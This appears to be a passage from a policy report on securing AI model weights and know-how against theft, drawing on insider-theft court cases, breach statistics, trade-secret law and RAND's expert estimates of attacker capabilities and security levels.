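The absence of a public copy is useful evidence about leaks by careless or indignant employees and thefts by hackers looking for fame, because such people would probably put the files online. It is much weaker evidence about spies and competitors. Suppose a hacker who stole a model for fame would publish it nine times out of ten. The absence of a public copy is then ten times as likely if no such theft took place as if one did. But if an intelligence service would let a stolen model become public only once in a hundred cases, the absence of a public copy is almost equally likely whether or not the service has the weights,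 so it should hardly change anyone's opinion.

A thief who wants an advantage has good reasons to keep the theft secret. Publishing the weights would give them to the thief's rivals and prompt the developer to fix the weakness that let the thief in. A company that secretly used a competitor's model would also risk a lawsuit if it were found out. So the lack of public copies doesn't show that the developers' security works against well-resourced attackers.

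It would be just as much of a mistake to conclude that states have already stolen the leading closed models, because no positive evidence of such a theft is publicly known. That evidence could be a defector's testimony, a seized computer with the weights on it, or a rival's model whose internal numbers match the original too closely to be a coincidence. The lack of public copies is consistent with a quiet theft, but also with nobody having succeeded, or nobody capable having tried very hard yet. RAND's experts may be right that the vast majority of well-resourced attacks stay secret. That would make the public record less informative about theft in general, but it wouldn't show that any particular model had been stolen.

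Developers know more than the public because they can examine their own logs, but they may also be wrong. Fireworks took weeks to establish what had happened after it learned of an intrusion, and a developer that has never noticed an intruder has less reason to look.

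## Court records: theft by insiders and what the law can recover

Companies seldom publish the details of a theft by their own staff, but a court case can force them to. Prosecutors and plaintiffs have to say which files someone took, when, and how the owner found out. These records vary in reliability. An indictment or a civil complaint contains one side's allegations, a guilty plea is an admission, and a criminal conviction at trial means the prosecution persuaded a jury beyond reasonable doubt. They cover only cases in which the owner noticed the copying, could name a suspect and was willing to go to court.

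### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's first indictment in the case, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), his job gave him permission to read confidential information about the chips, the software that manages them and the models they support. Google restricted its most sensitive files to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees. Google also required two-factor authentication, logged file transfers, and compared where employees used their badges with where they logged in.

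According to the indictment, Ding uploaded confidential material to a personal online account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He allegedly first used ordinary software on his work laptop to turn the contents into new documents. Prosecutors alleged that this got them past Google's data-loss-prevention system, which looks for suspicious transfers (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*).

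In June 2022 a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent almost five months in China from late October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

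On 2 December 2023 Ding moved more files to a second personal account. Google's monitoring caught this upload, though it had missed the earlier ones, and by 8 December an investigator had questioned him. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He did not mention the hundreds of files he had taken earlier.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. This led Google to search his network activity history, where it found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

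The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. By then, he had signed a statement swearing that he had no copies left.

Counts of what he took vary. The first indictment alleged more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice raised this to more than 1,000 in new charges in February 2025. By 2026 the government's total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives 14,000 "files", probably a slip for pages. The trial concerned only the 105 documents that the government said contained trade secrets. They described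 Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates them. None of the charges concerned model weights or training data.

Ding's lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets, arguing that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If that number is right, the many-holders formula gives an 80 per cent chance of a leak within a year, even with an annual risk of only one in 100,000 per person. In January 2026 the jury took three hours to reject the defence and convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret.

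Economic espionage is the graver crime because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the government needn't have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. Even so, he threw out all seven espionage convictions in August 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that by late 2023, months after the uploads ended, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria left the theft convictions in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes an order in which he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

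On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, citing the broadcaster KQED, reports that the sentence also included two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing.

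It is unclear whether anyone else has the documents. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says the material is "still gone", but the FBI found more than 500 of the files in Ding's account. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and the prosecution had to prove only that he stole the secrets, not that he shared them. The only known leak is to Ding, whose accounts the FBI has searched, but no search can rule out that he made another copy.

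### Anthony Levandowski and Xuechen Li

The best-known earlier case also began at Google. Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer in its self-driving car project, which was later spun off as Waymo. Waymo alleged in its complaint that in December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from a design server and copied them from his work laptop to a removable drive. He resigned in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that summer. Waymo became more suspicious in December 2016, when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. It sued Uber in February 2017, 14 months after the download.

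Judge William Alsup, who later presided over the Books3 case against Anthropic, ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from the disputed technology and to do what it could to get the files back. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets, and Waymo never showed that the 14,000 files had reached Uber's servers. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018, before the jury reached a verdict. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information.

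Prosecutors charged Levandowski himself with 33 counts in 2019. He admitted downloading thousands of files but pleaded guilty to stealing just one, an internal document that tracked the project's progress. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020 but postponed the start because of the pandemic. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any time.

In August 2025 the AI developer xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that on 25 July, three days before he resigned, Li copied confidential files about its Grok models from his work laptop to a personal storage system. It says it discovered this on 11 August in a routine review of its security logs, and that Li then admitted in writing to taking files. In September a judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor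 until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its information. The emergency order was meant to prevent harm while the case continued and did not decide whether he was liable.

xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of recruiting its staff to get at its secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to file a new version, because xAI had said too little about anything OpenAI itself had done. A company that traces its files to a former employee still has to prove separately that the new employer asked for them or used them.

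| | Ding | Levandowski | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Authorised by his job | Authorised by his job | Authorised by his job |
| **Copying** | 1,255 documents over about a year, by the government's count | About 14,000 files in December 2015, by Waymo's count | Confidential files on one day in July 2025, as xAI alleges |
| **Discovery** | 19 months after the first upload | Some months after he left | 17 days after the copying, as xAI alleges |
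| **Legal result** | Theft convictions, under appeal | Guilty plea on one count, then a pardon | No finding of liability in the orders described here |

In all three cases the employee had legitimate access, used everyday equipment or software, and finished copying before the employer found out. On these accounts, none of them had to break into a system. The theory of access control would lead one to expect this pattern. But three cases are very few, and court records exaggerate how often copying is finished before the employer finds out, because if an employer's software blocks an upload, there may be no stolen file and nothing to sue over. Google caught Ding's December 2023 upload within six days, and without his earlier uploads, the December one might have ended with the signed statement and no publicity.

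The delays also differ too much to give a typical figure. Ding's first upload went unnoticed for more than a year and a half. xAI's review took about two and a half weeks, if its account is right, but that is still ample time to make another copy.

### How often insiders are responsible

The American telecommunications company Verizon counts data breaches each year in its widely used *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2024 edition covered 10,626 confirmed breaches and attributed 65 per cent to outsiders and 35 per cent to insiders. The insider share had been about 20 per cent the year before. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data definitely reached someone unauthorised. It defines insiders as an organisation's own people, such as employees, contractors and interns. Suppliers and other business partners are in a separate category, although many of them would be insiders by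 CISA's definition.

Verizon classed 73 per cent of the insider breaches in the 2024 edition as errors, such as sending a document to the wrong person. Everything else insiders did, including deliberate theft, made up about 9 per cent of all breaches. Verizon had also received many more records from organisations that collect compulsory breach notices, many of which report such errors, so the rise in insiders' share of breaches from 20 to 35 per cent doesn't show that employees had become more careless or less honest.

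Verizon's cases come from its own investigators and from other organisations that choose to contribute, so they are not a random sample. They also lean towards personal data, whose loss companies often have to report. A misdirected email counts as much as the loss of a company's most valuable secret. An AI developer therefore can't use the 9 per cent to estimate what share of its own risk comes from insiders, though the much larger share of errors suggests that it should worry about honest employees as well as thieves.

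### What an owner must do to have a trade secret

Copying confidential files is not automatically a crime in the United States. The information has to qualify as a trade secret, which under federal law means passing three tests:

1. The information is not generally known, or easy to find out by legitimate means, among people who could profit from it.
2. It has economic value because it is not generally known.
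3. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Ding's lawyers disputed all three, telling the jury that Google had published much of the technology in patents, that single documents were worth little without billions of dollars of equipment, and that Google used its "Confidential" label so loosely that it appeared on a cartoon. Prosecutors could point to the badges, logs, restricted files and employment agreements. Measures can be reasonable without being perfect, since otherwise any successful theft would show that the stolen material had never been a trade secret.

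The third test gives owners a legal reason to restrict access even when they doubt the restrictions will stop a determined insider. An AI developer that let all its staff copy its weights freely would be easier to steal from and would also have a weaker case after a theft. The test doesn't require owners to spend enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

Trade-secret law allows a competitor to discover a secret independently, or to buy the product and work out how it was made. It forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. It also applies to people who use or disclose a secret when they know, or should know, that someone obtained it improperly.

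### What a court can order

A company can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or under state law. It usually wants an injunction first, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The court can forbid a former employee to use the files, make him hand over his devices for inspection, and punish him if he disobeys, but it cannot make him forget what he has read. Under the federal act, a court also cannot bar someone from a new job merely because of what he knows, so the company needs evidence that he is likely to misuse that knowledge.

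In extraordinary circumstances, the act lets a judge order a seizure without warning the other side. The owner must show, among other things, that the other side would otherwise hide or destroy the material. This is the closest the law comes to recalling a copy, and it can work when the material is on one laptop in a known place. But the owner has to describe what officers should seize and where it is, which is impossible for a copy the owner doesn't know about.

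A court can award damages for what the owner lost and any further gain the thief made, or else a reasonable fee for the use. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that award. Uber compensated Waymo with shares, but this did not make Waymo's designs any more secret.

Only prosecutors can seek prison terms. Each count of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years and a fine of $250,000, and each count of economic espionage up to 15 years and $5 million, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The crime is complete very early. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* describes a hearing at which Chhabria doubted that Ding had committed a new theft by downloading files from his own online account, since he "already appropriated the trade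 secrets" when he uploaded them. The owner still has to find each further copy, whether or not it counts as a separate crime.

### When publication ends the secret

All these remedies depend on there still being a secret to protect. Arnaldo Lerma, a former Scientologist, tested this in 1995 by posting some of the church's confidential teachings on the internet. He had taken them from an open court file in Los Angeles, which had been available for more than two years, although church members kept borrowing it so that nobody else could read it. The Religious Technology Center, which holds the rights to the teachings, obtained an order under which federal marshals seized Lerma's computer and disks. It also sued *The Washington Post*, which had got its own copy from the court and quoted from it.

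In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled for the newspaper on the trade-secret claim. She wrote that a secret posted on the internet is "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve". The person who first posts it may be liable, but someone who merely downloads it has done nothing improper. Seizing Lerma's computer had removed only his own copies.

*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* reached a similar result for software. The association licensed the scrambling system for DVDs, and in late 1999 a program called DeCSS, which undid the scrambling, appeared online. The association sued Andrew Bunner, who had not worked out the method himself, and many others who had posted the program. A California court ordered them to take it down. In 2004 an appeals court overturned the order because DeCSS had spread so widely before the first hearing that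 the association had not shown there was still a secret to protect.

The Bunner court said that a trade secret may survive being posted online if the posting is so obscure or brief that the relevant people don't learn of it. An owner who finds a file on a little-used website within an hour of its posting might still have a trade secret, particularly if the server's logs show that nobody downloaded it. Weights that thousands of people have downloaded from a torrent are in the same position as DeCSS. No legal rule sets how many downloads end protection, so an owner has a strong reason to act at once.

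A thief may still owe damages or go to prison after a secret becomes public, because it was secret when he took it. But the owner can no longer stop strangers from using the information, and if a dangerous model has leaked, those strangers may be a bigger concern than the thief.

### Copyright survives publication

Copyright does not depend on secrecy, so a stolen program is still under copyright after it has been posted on a thousand websites. Brinkema's court threw out the trade-secret claim over the Scientology texts but later found that Lerma had infringed their copyright. It ordered him to pay $2,500, the minimum for five works.

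The owner can therefore keep acting against copies after a leak, but only one copy or one host at a time. Under American law, a website that promptly removes material when the owner complains is generally protected from damages for what its users posted, so most comply. But someone can post the same file elsewhere the next day. Takedown notices can also hit the wrong targets, as Anthropic's did over Claude Code, and they don't work for a file on a private computer because there is no host to send them to.

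Copyright clearly covers source code, though not the ideas behind it. For datasets, it covers creative content and sometimes an original selection, but not facts. A hospital can't claim copyright in its patients' blood pressure readings, so it would have to rely on privacy law. Protection for weights is the least certain, because a training program sets the numbers and American copyright requires a human author. Developers have sent takedown notices for weights, and hosts have often complied without waiting for a court to rule.

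In 2000 the film studios won a court order stopping the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing DeCSS. They used a separate American law that bans tools for defeating copy protection, whether or not the tools are secret. An appeals court upheld the order, but DeCSS remained easy to find.

### Whether deterrence makes recall unnecessary

Perhaps it doesn't matter that courts can't recall a file, if the threat of punishment stops people from taking it. The law handles many irreversible harms, such as murder, by deterring them. The absence of public copies of the leading closed models is at least consistent with deterrence working.

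Deterrence is most likely to work on people like the three engineers, because their employers knew their names and they had careers to lose. Ding's lawyers argued that publicity had already achieved deterrence, because he would "never again hold a position of trust at a technology company" and might have to leave the country. Chhabria still thought Ding should go to prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the ordinary range was zero to six months, and Chhabria gave him a sentence above that range.

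The sentences are nonetheless short compared with the maximum. Peter Kim, who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them in his next job at a Chinese start-up, got eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. A Bay Area man got 46 months for taking secrets about detecting missile launches, according to the department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. Nobody knows that chance, but if investigators caught one thief in ten and each of those caught served a year, the average penalty for a theft would be about five weeks in prison.

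Ding copied Google's documents although he had signed an agreement not to keep them and had been trained to protect them. Deterrence may still stop other people, who would never appear in court records, but his case shows that it can't be the only defence when a single copy is enough to lose the secret. Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents, which made up most of the insider breaches Verizon counted.

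Anonymous people have less to fear from the law, because a court can't sentence someone who hasn't been identified, such as the message board user who first posted LLaMA. People who download a leaked model in private are even harder to find, and there may be thousands of them.

A victim may be unable to bring a foreign company or state to court even after identifying it. In October 2026 the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as his business network. Such sanctions usually freeze assets under American control and stop Americans from doing business with the target. They hurt a company that needs American customers or banks, but they can't delete a file in Shanghai, and Ding's lawyers had already said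 that Zhisuan was defunct.

Prosecuting a state's own officers is mostly symbolic. The US charged five members of the Chinese army in 2014 with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial there. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, is an exception. He travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet a GE Aviation engineer whom he thought he had recruited, but the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgium arrested Xu and sent him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. Belgium could arrest him because he needed an insider and travelled to meet him, a risk that officers who hack companies from their own country don't take.

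## Expert judgement: how hard it is to stop each kind of attacker

Court records and incident reports contain little about foreign intelligence services that steal weights and keep quiet, so the main public evidence about such attackers is the opinion of professionals who study, attack or defend computer systems. RAND collected these opinions for studies of model weights in 2024 and AI developers' know-how in 2026. The experts largely agreed on how hard it is to stop amateurs and ordinary criminals, but agreed much less about states.

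### How RAND collected its estimates

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Four were independent experts who used to work at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a developer's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Readers can't check those private cases, but without them the list would miss some of what the most capable attackers do.

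RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation:

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
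| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state behind them, for a year | $10 million | Standard operations by many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states consider most important |

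For each vector, the experts estimated how likely one operation by each class of attacker was to succeed. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are RAND's summary of their opinions, not exact averages. RAND also overruled claims that known cases contradicted, such as that a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done several times.

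### What the scores show

A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. The table gives RAND's scores for nine of the 38 vectors.

| Vector | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: syndicate or insider | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
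| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a recruit hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

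Scores rise from left to right partly because RAND defined each class as having all the abilities of the weaker ones, so where a row rises is more informative than the fact that it rises. Bribery and extortion go from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a syndicate or insider, the only three-point rise between neighbouring classes. Getting a recruit hired scores 1 even for a syndicate, but 5 for a top-priority state operation. A developer that screens job applicants with ordinary criminals in mind may therefore overlook an employee planted by a state.

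Amateurs never score more than 3, and reach 3 on only three vectors: deceiving staff, using exposed credentials and attacking outdated software. A top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, including all those in two of RAND's nine categories (human intelligence and running unauthorised code). A developer that spent its whole security budget on software would still be exposed to human methods that the experts rated just as feasible for such an attacker.

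Nine attack vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and more than 1 for at least one kind of state operation, although RAND puts the number at eight in its text. RAND warned that many companies may not be thinking about these vectors at all, so the list is useful even if the scores are rough.

RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only widely available protection, and many AI developers presumably do better. It also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks had to follow. The percentages are therefore not the chances of losing the weights. For example, if a theft takes three independent steps and the attacker scores 4 (60 to 80 per cent) on each, the chance of completing all three is between 0.6³ and 0.8³, or 22 to 51 per cent.

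It's also hard to separate insiders from criminal groups, because RAND put both in OC3 on the grounds that defending against either costs about the same. RAND said in one place that the scores apply to the most capable attacker in a class, and in another that they apply to an arbitrary one, which could make a big difference in a class this mixed. The score of 4 for bribery is little help in judging the risk from a disgruntled engineer, who already has access and doesn't need to bribe anyone. The experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk, which fits the court cases.

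Nobody can check the scores against a record of successes and failures, because an expert who estimates a state's chance of stealing weights may never find out whether one did. RAND thought its assessments might well be too low. States may have methods the experts had never heard of, and they can reuse expensive tools from earlier operations, so a new attack can cost them much less than someone starting from nothing would have to spend.

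### What each security level demands

RAND used the scores to decide what protection each class of attacker calls for. In general, it assigned a security measure to the lowest level whose corresponding attacker scored more than 1 on the attack the measure was meant to stop. It then adjusted the lists in discussions with the experts. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

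| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud security, access control, logs, and sign-in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Most lone professionals and untargeted attacks | Weights only on servers, controlled encryption keys, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
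| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated storage, egress limits built into hardware, encryption in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Storage on a disconnected network, supervision of everyone with access, keys with no recovery system, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could meet every SL2 requirement and still lose its weights to an employee with the kind of access Linwei Ding had at Google. SL3 is the first level designed to stop such an employee. It requires the developer to give fewer people access and to have them use the weights through software that makes copying difficult.

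The experts disagreed about how far to reduce that number. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless it was cut drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The many-holders formula suggests that such a cut would greatly reduce the risk of independent leaks. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent per person per year, going from 1,000 holders to 30 lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 63 to 3 per cent. RAND's proposed software could make the choice easier, because a researcher who can run experiments but can't copy the file poses much less risk.

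At SL4 and above, security interferes with almost everything a developer does. RAND does not trust software alone at the most important points, so the developer has to build safeguards into hardware and may have to redesign its data centres. At most organisations, some staff have emergency access to keys. SL5 bans this, so anyone who loses a key may lose the data it protects. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

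The required number of independent security layers doubles from two to four to eight, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. Eight layers that share a weakness offer less protection than eight independent ones. For example, if the same administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker may only need to bribe that person.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. It thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies, as well as new equipment for running models under such tight restrictions.

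### Why weights are easier to guard than know-how

Model weights are easier to protect because the files are large, most users need only the model's answers, and a developer can keep the weights in a few places. A developer that lets researchers keep copies on their own machines loses much of its control over the weights, even though the files are still large.

Know-how has none of these advantages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, improvements in this know-how halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of improvements would cut the computing power needed to an eighth. A thief who learned them could save as much,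 but would still need chips, data and skilled engineers.

Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, including six new ones that matter mainly because people can communicate know-how in words or pictures. For example, a former employee may talk about past work, or a stranger may read a researcher's screen on a train.

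The participants considered human methods highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, who scored only 1 for bribery and extortion in the 2024 study. The ratings probably differ mainly because people can reveal know-how without being bribed. A hobbyist is unlikely to persuade an engineer to copy several terabytes of weights, but might hear her explain a new training method after a conference talk.

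The two studies' scores are not directly comparable. In the later study, experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not how often they expected it to work. An attack that all twenty thought feasible could get the highest score even if they expected it to succeed only half the time.

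Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the SL2 rule keeping weights on servers removes whole categories of attack on laptops and other personal devices. No such rule can cover know-how, because it exists in code, documents, messages, slides and people's memories. They think isolating it completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The most valuable know-how is not necessarily the hardest to steal. Workshop participants said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

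Stolen know-how takes more work to exploit than stolen weights, but a thief with enough resources can apply it to several generations of models. A thief can also learn some of a developer's techniques from its weights, so protecting the know-how requires protecting the weights too.

To protect know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people, if any, know all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. The fifth bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site.

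Compartments limit what any one person can reveal, though they don't make that person less likely to talk. They are awkward for AI research, which often combines ideas from different areas. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can undermine them by showing an engineer material from a compartment she isn't allowed to enter.

The table compares the artefacts with know-how, which has no single file to protect.

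| | Typical size | Who holds it | Best available protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Up to terabytes | Potentially a few people, since most users need only answers | Central storage, software that prevents copying, egress limits, encryption in use |
| **Source code** | Far smaller than weights, though a training system may run to tens of thousands of lines | Many researchers and engineers | Separate repositories, access only for those who need it, controlled work computers |
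| **Datasets** | Often terabytes | Many people who collect and clean the data, and sometimes outside suppliers | Central storage and restricted access for the private parts |
| **Know-how** | From one sentence to a complex engineering system | Researchers, engineers, managers and former employees | Compartmentalisation, staff training and vetting |

The row on datasets is partly an inference, because neither RAND study examined in detail how to protect them. A large private dataset should be harder to steal than a small one, as is the case with weights. But people who clean data often have to read the examples, so a developer can't keep the data from them the way it can keep weights from people who only need a model's answers.

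### Security plans in 2026

By the end of 2023, several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published policies that tied security to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND noted in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. Without a list of measures and someone to inspect them, outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer could stop the class of attacker it promises to stop.

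*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt at such a list for the highest level. Its developers worked with leading AI companies, government partners and security experts for several months, and adapted an existing NIST catalogue of security controls. They acknowledge that some requirements depart significantly from current practice. The standard is incomplete because SL5 would also require many controls from other high-security rules, which later versions will map in detail. It gives AI developers a more definite target than RAND's outline, but its publication doesn't show that any of them has reached SL5.

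Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts what the field should do next. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first. Using trusted execution environments to protect weights and other sensitive components ranked fourth, procedures for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. RAND had already recommended encryption in use and similar hardware in 2024. The ranking suggests that these protections were still far from standard, though some developers may have made private progress since 2024.

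Deterrence came first, which also suggests that the experts did not expect companies to solve the problem alone. Gekker and colleagues argue that states pose threats to developers that no single company can handle. They suggest that governments should share secret intelligence about attackers and pay for security measures that a company couldn't justify commercially.

These studies agree on much, but they are not independent. Sella Nevo of RAND co-wrote both RAND studies and *AI Security Priorities*. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* and, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes, the 2024 RAND study. Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols, who also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, were among the experts RAND thanked in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its definition of SL5 from RAND. Experts from the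 same companies may also have learned about attacks from the same colleagues and reports, and interviewing more of them won't correct any mistaken belief they share.

Some of these experts also have a commercial interest. Irregular sells security testing and auditing, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations could expand the company's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendations may still be right, but an outsider should give more weight to reasons that don't depend on trusting the experts.

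### Whether a developer can keep a working model from a determined state

Experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed most sharply about top-priority state operations. Some believed no system could ever be a significant obstacle to one. Others thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, without the disconnected networks and other costly measures of SL4 and SL5.

The pessimists can point to severe breaches at organisations that took security very seriously, including US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. A state can spend years on one target, use software flaws that nobody else knows about and put pressure on employees. It may also control the country where the developer works. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign state acting in secret, and RAND warned that protection would be much harder if the intelligence services of the developer's own government were willing to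 act against it at home.

A model in daily use also needs a connection that lets questions in and answers out. RAND believed in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Even its SL5 design, which calls for a disconnected network, exempts weights in production use, the case that matters most to a company selling access.

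The optimists' best argument is that customers need only a model's answers, not its weights. A developer can put the weights behind a small, specialised device that performs only the necessary calculations, and can examine that device far more thoroughly than an ordinary computer network. The weights file is also large, which gives the defender another chance to stop the theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that bold measures are necessary, but that there are clear opportunities to adapt existing and new solutions to the AI industry's practical needs.

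The experts' backgrounds may explain part of their disagreement. In the 2026 study of know-how, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that the others don't, but they may also be used to protecting secrets almost regardless of cost.

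The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because even SL5 would not make weights completely safe. RAND defined it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so a developer that achieved it might still lose its weights to an operation it failed to stop. The claim that no protection could make any difference is much stronger. Past breaches don't prove it, because the organisations involved did not have the specialised hardware that RAND proposed.

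For a stored copy on a disconnected network, the optimists have a reasonable case, although RAND's experts gave a top-priority operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of reaching such a network at an average technology company. For a copy that serves customers every day, the pessimists have the better case until someone builds and tests the equipment. Attacks by hired experts can show that a system is too weak, but they can't show that it would stop a state, because a developer can't hire 1,000 people with a state's secret methods.

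Partial protection may still be worthwhile. Even the most capable states carry out few top-priority operations, so a developer that only such an operation could rob has far fewer attackers to worry about. RAND's upper budget of $1 billion for such an operation is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. A state with enough chips and skilled researchers might therefore do better to train its own model, but a state without them would have more reason to keep trying to steal one.

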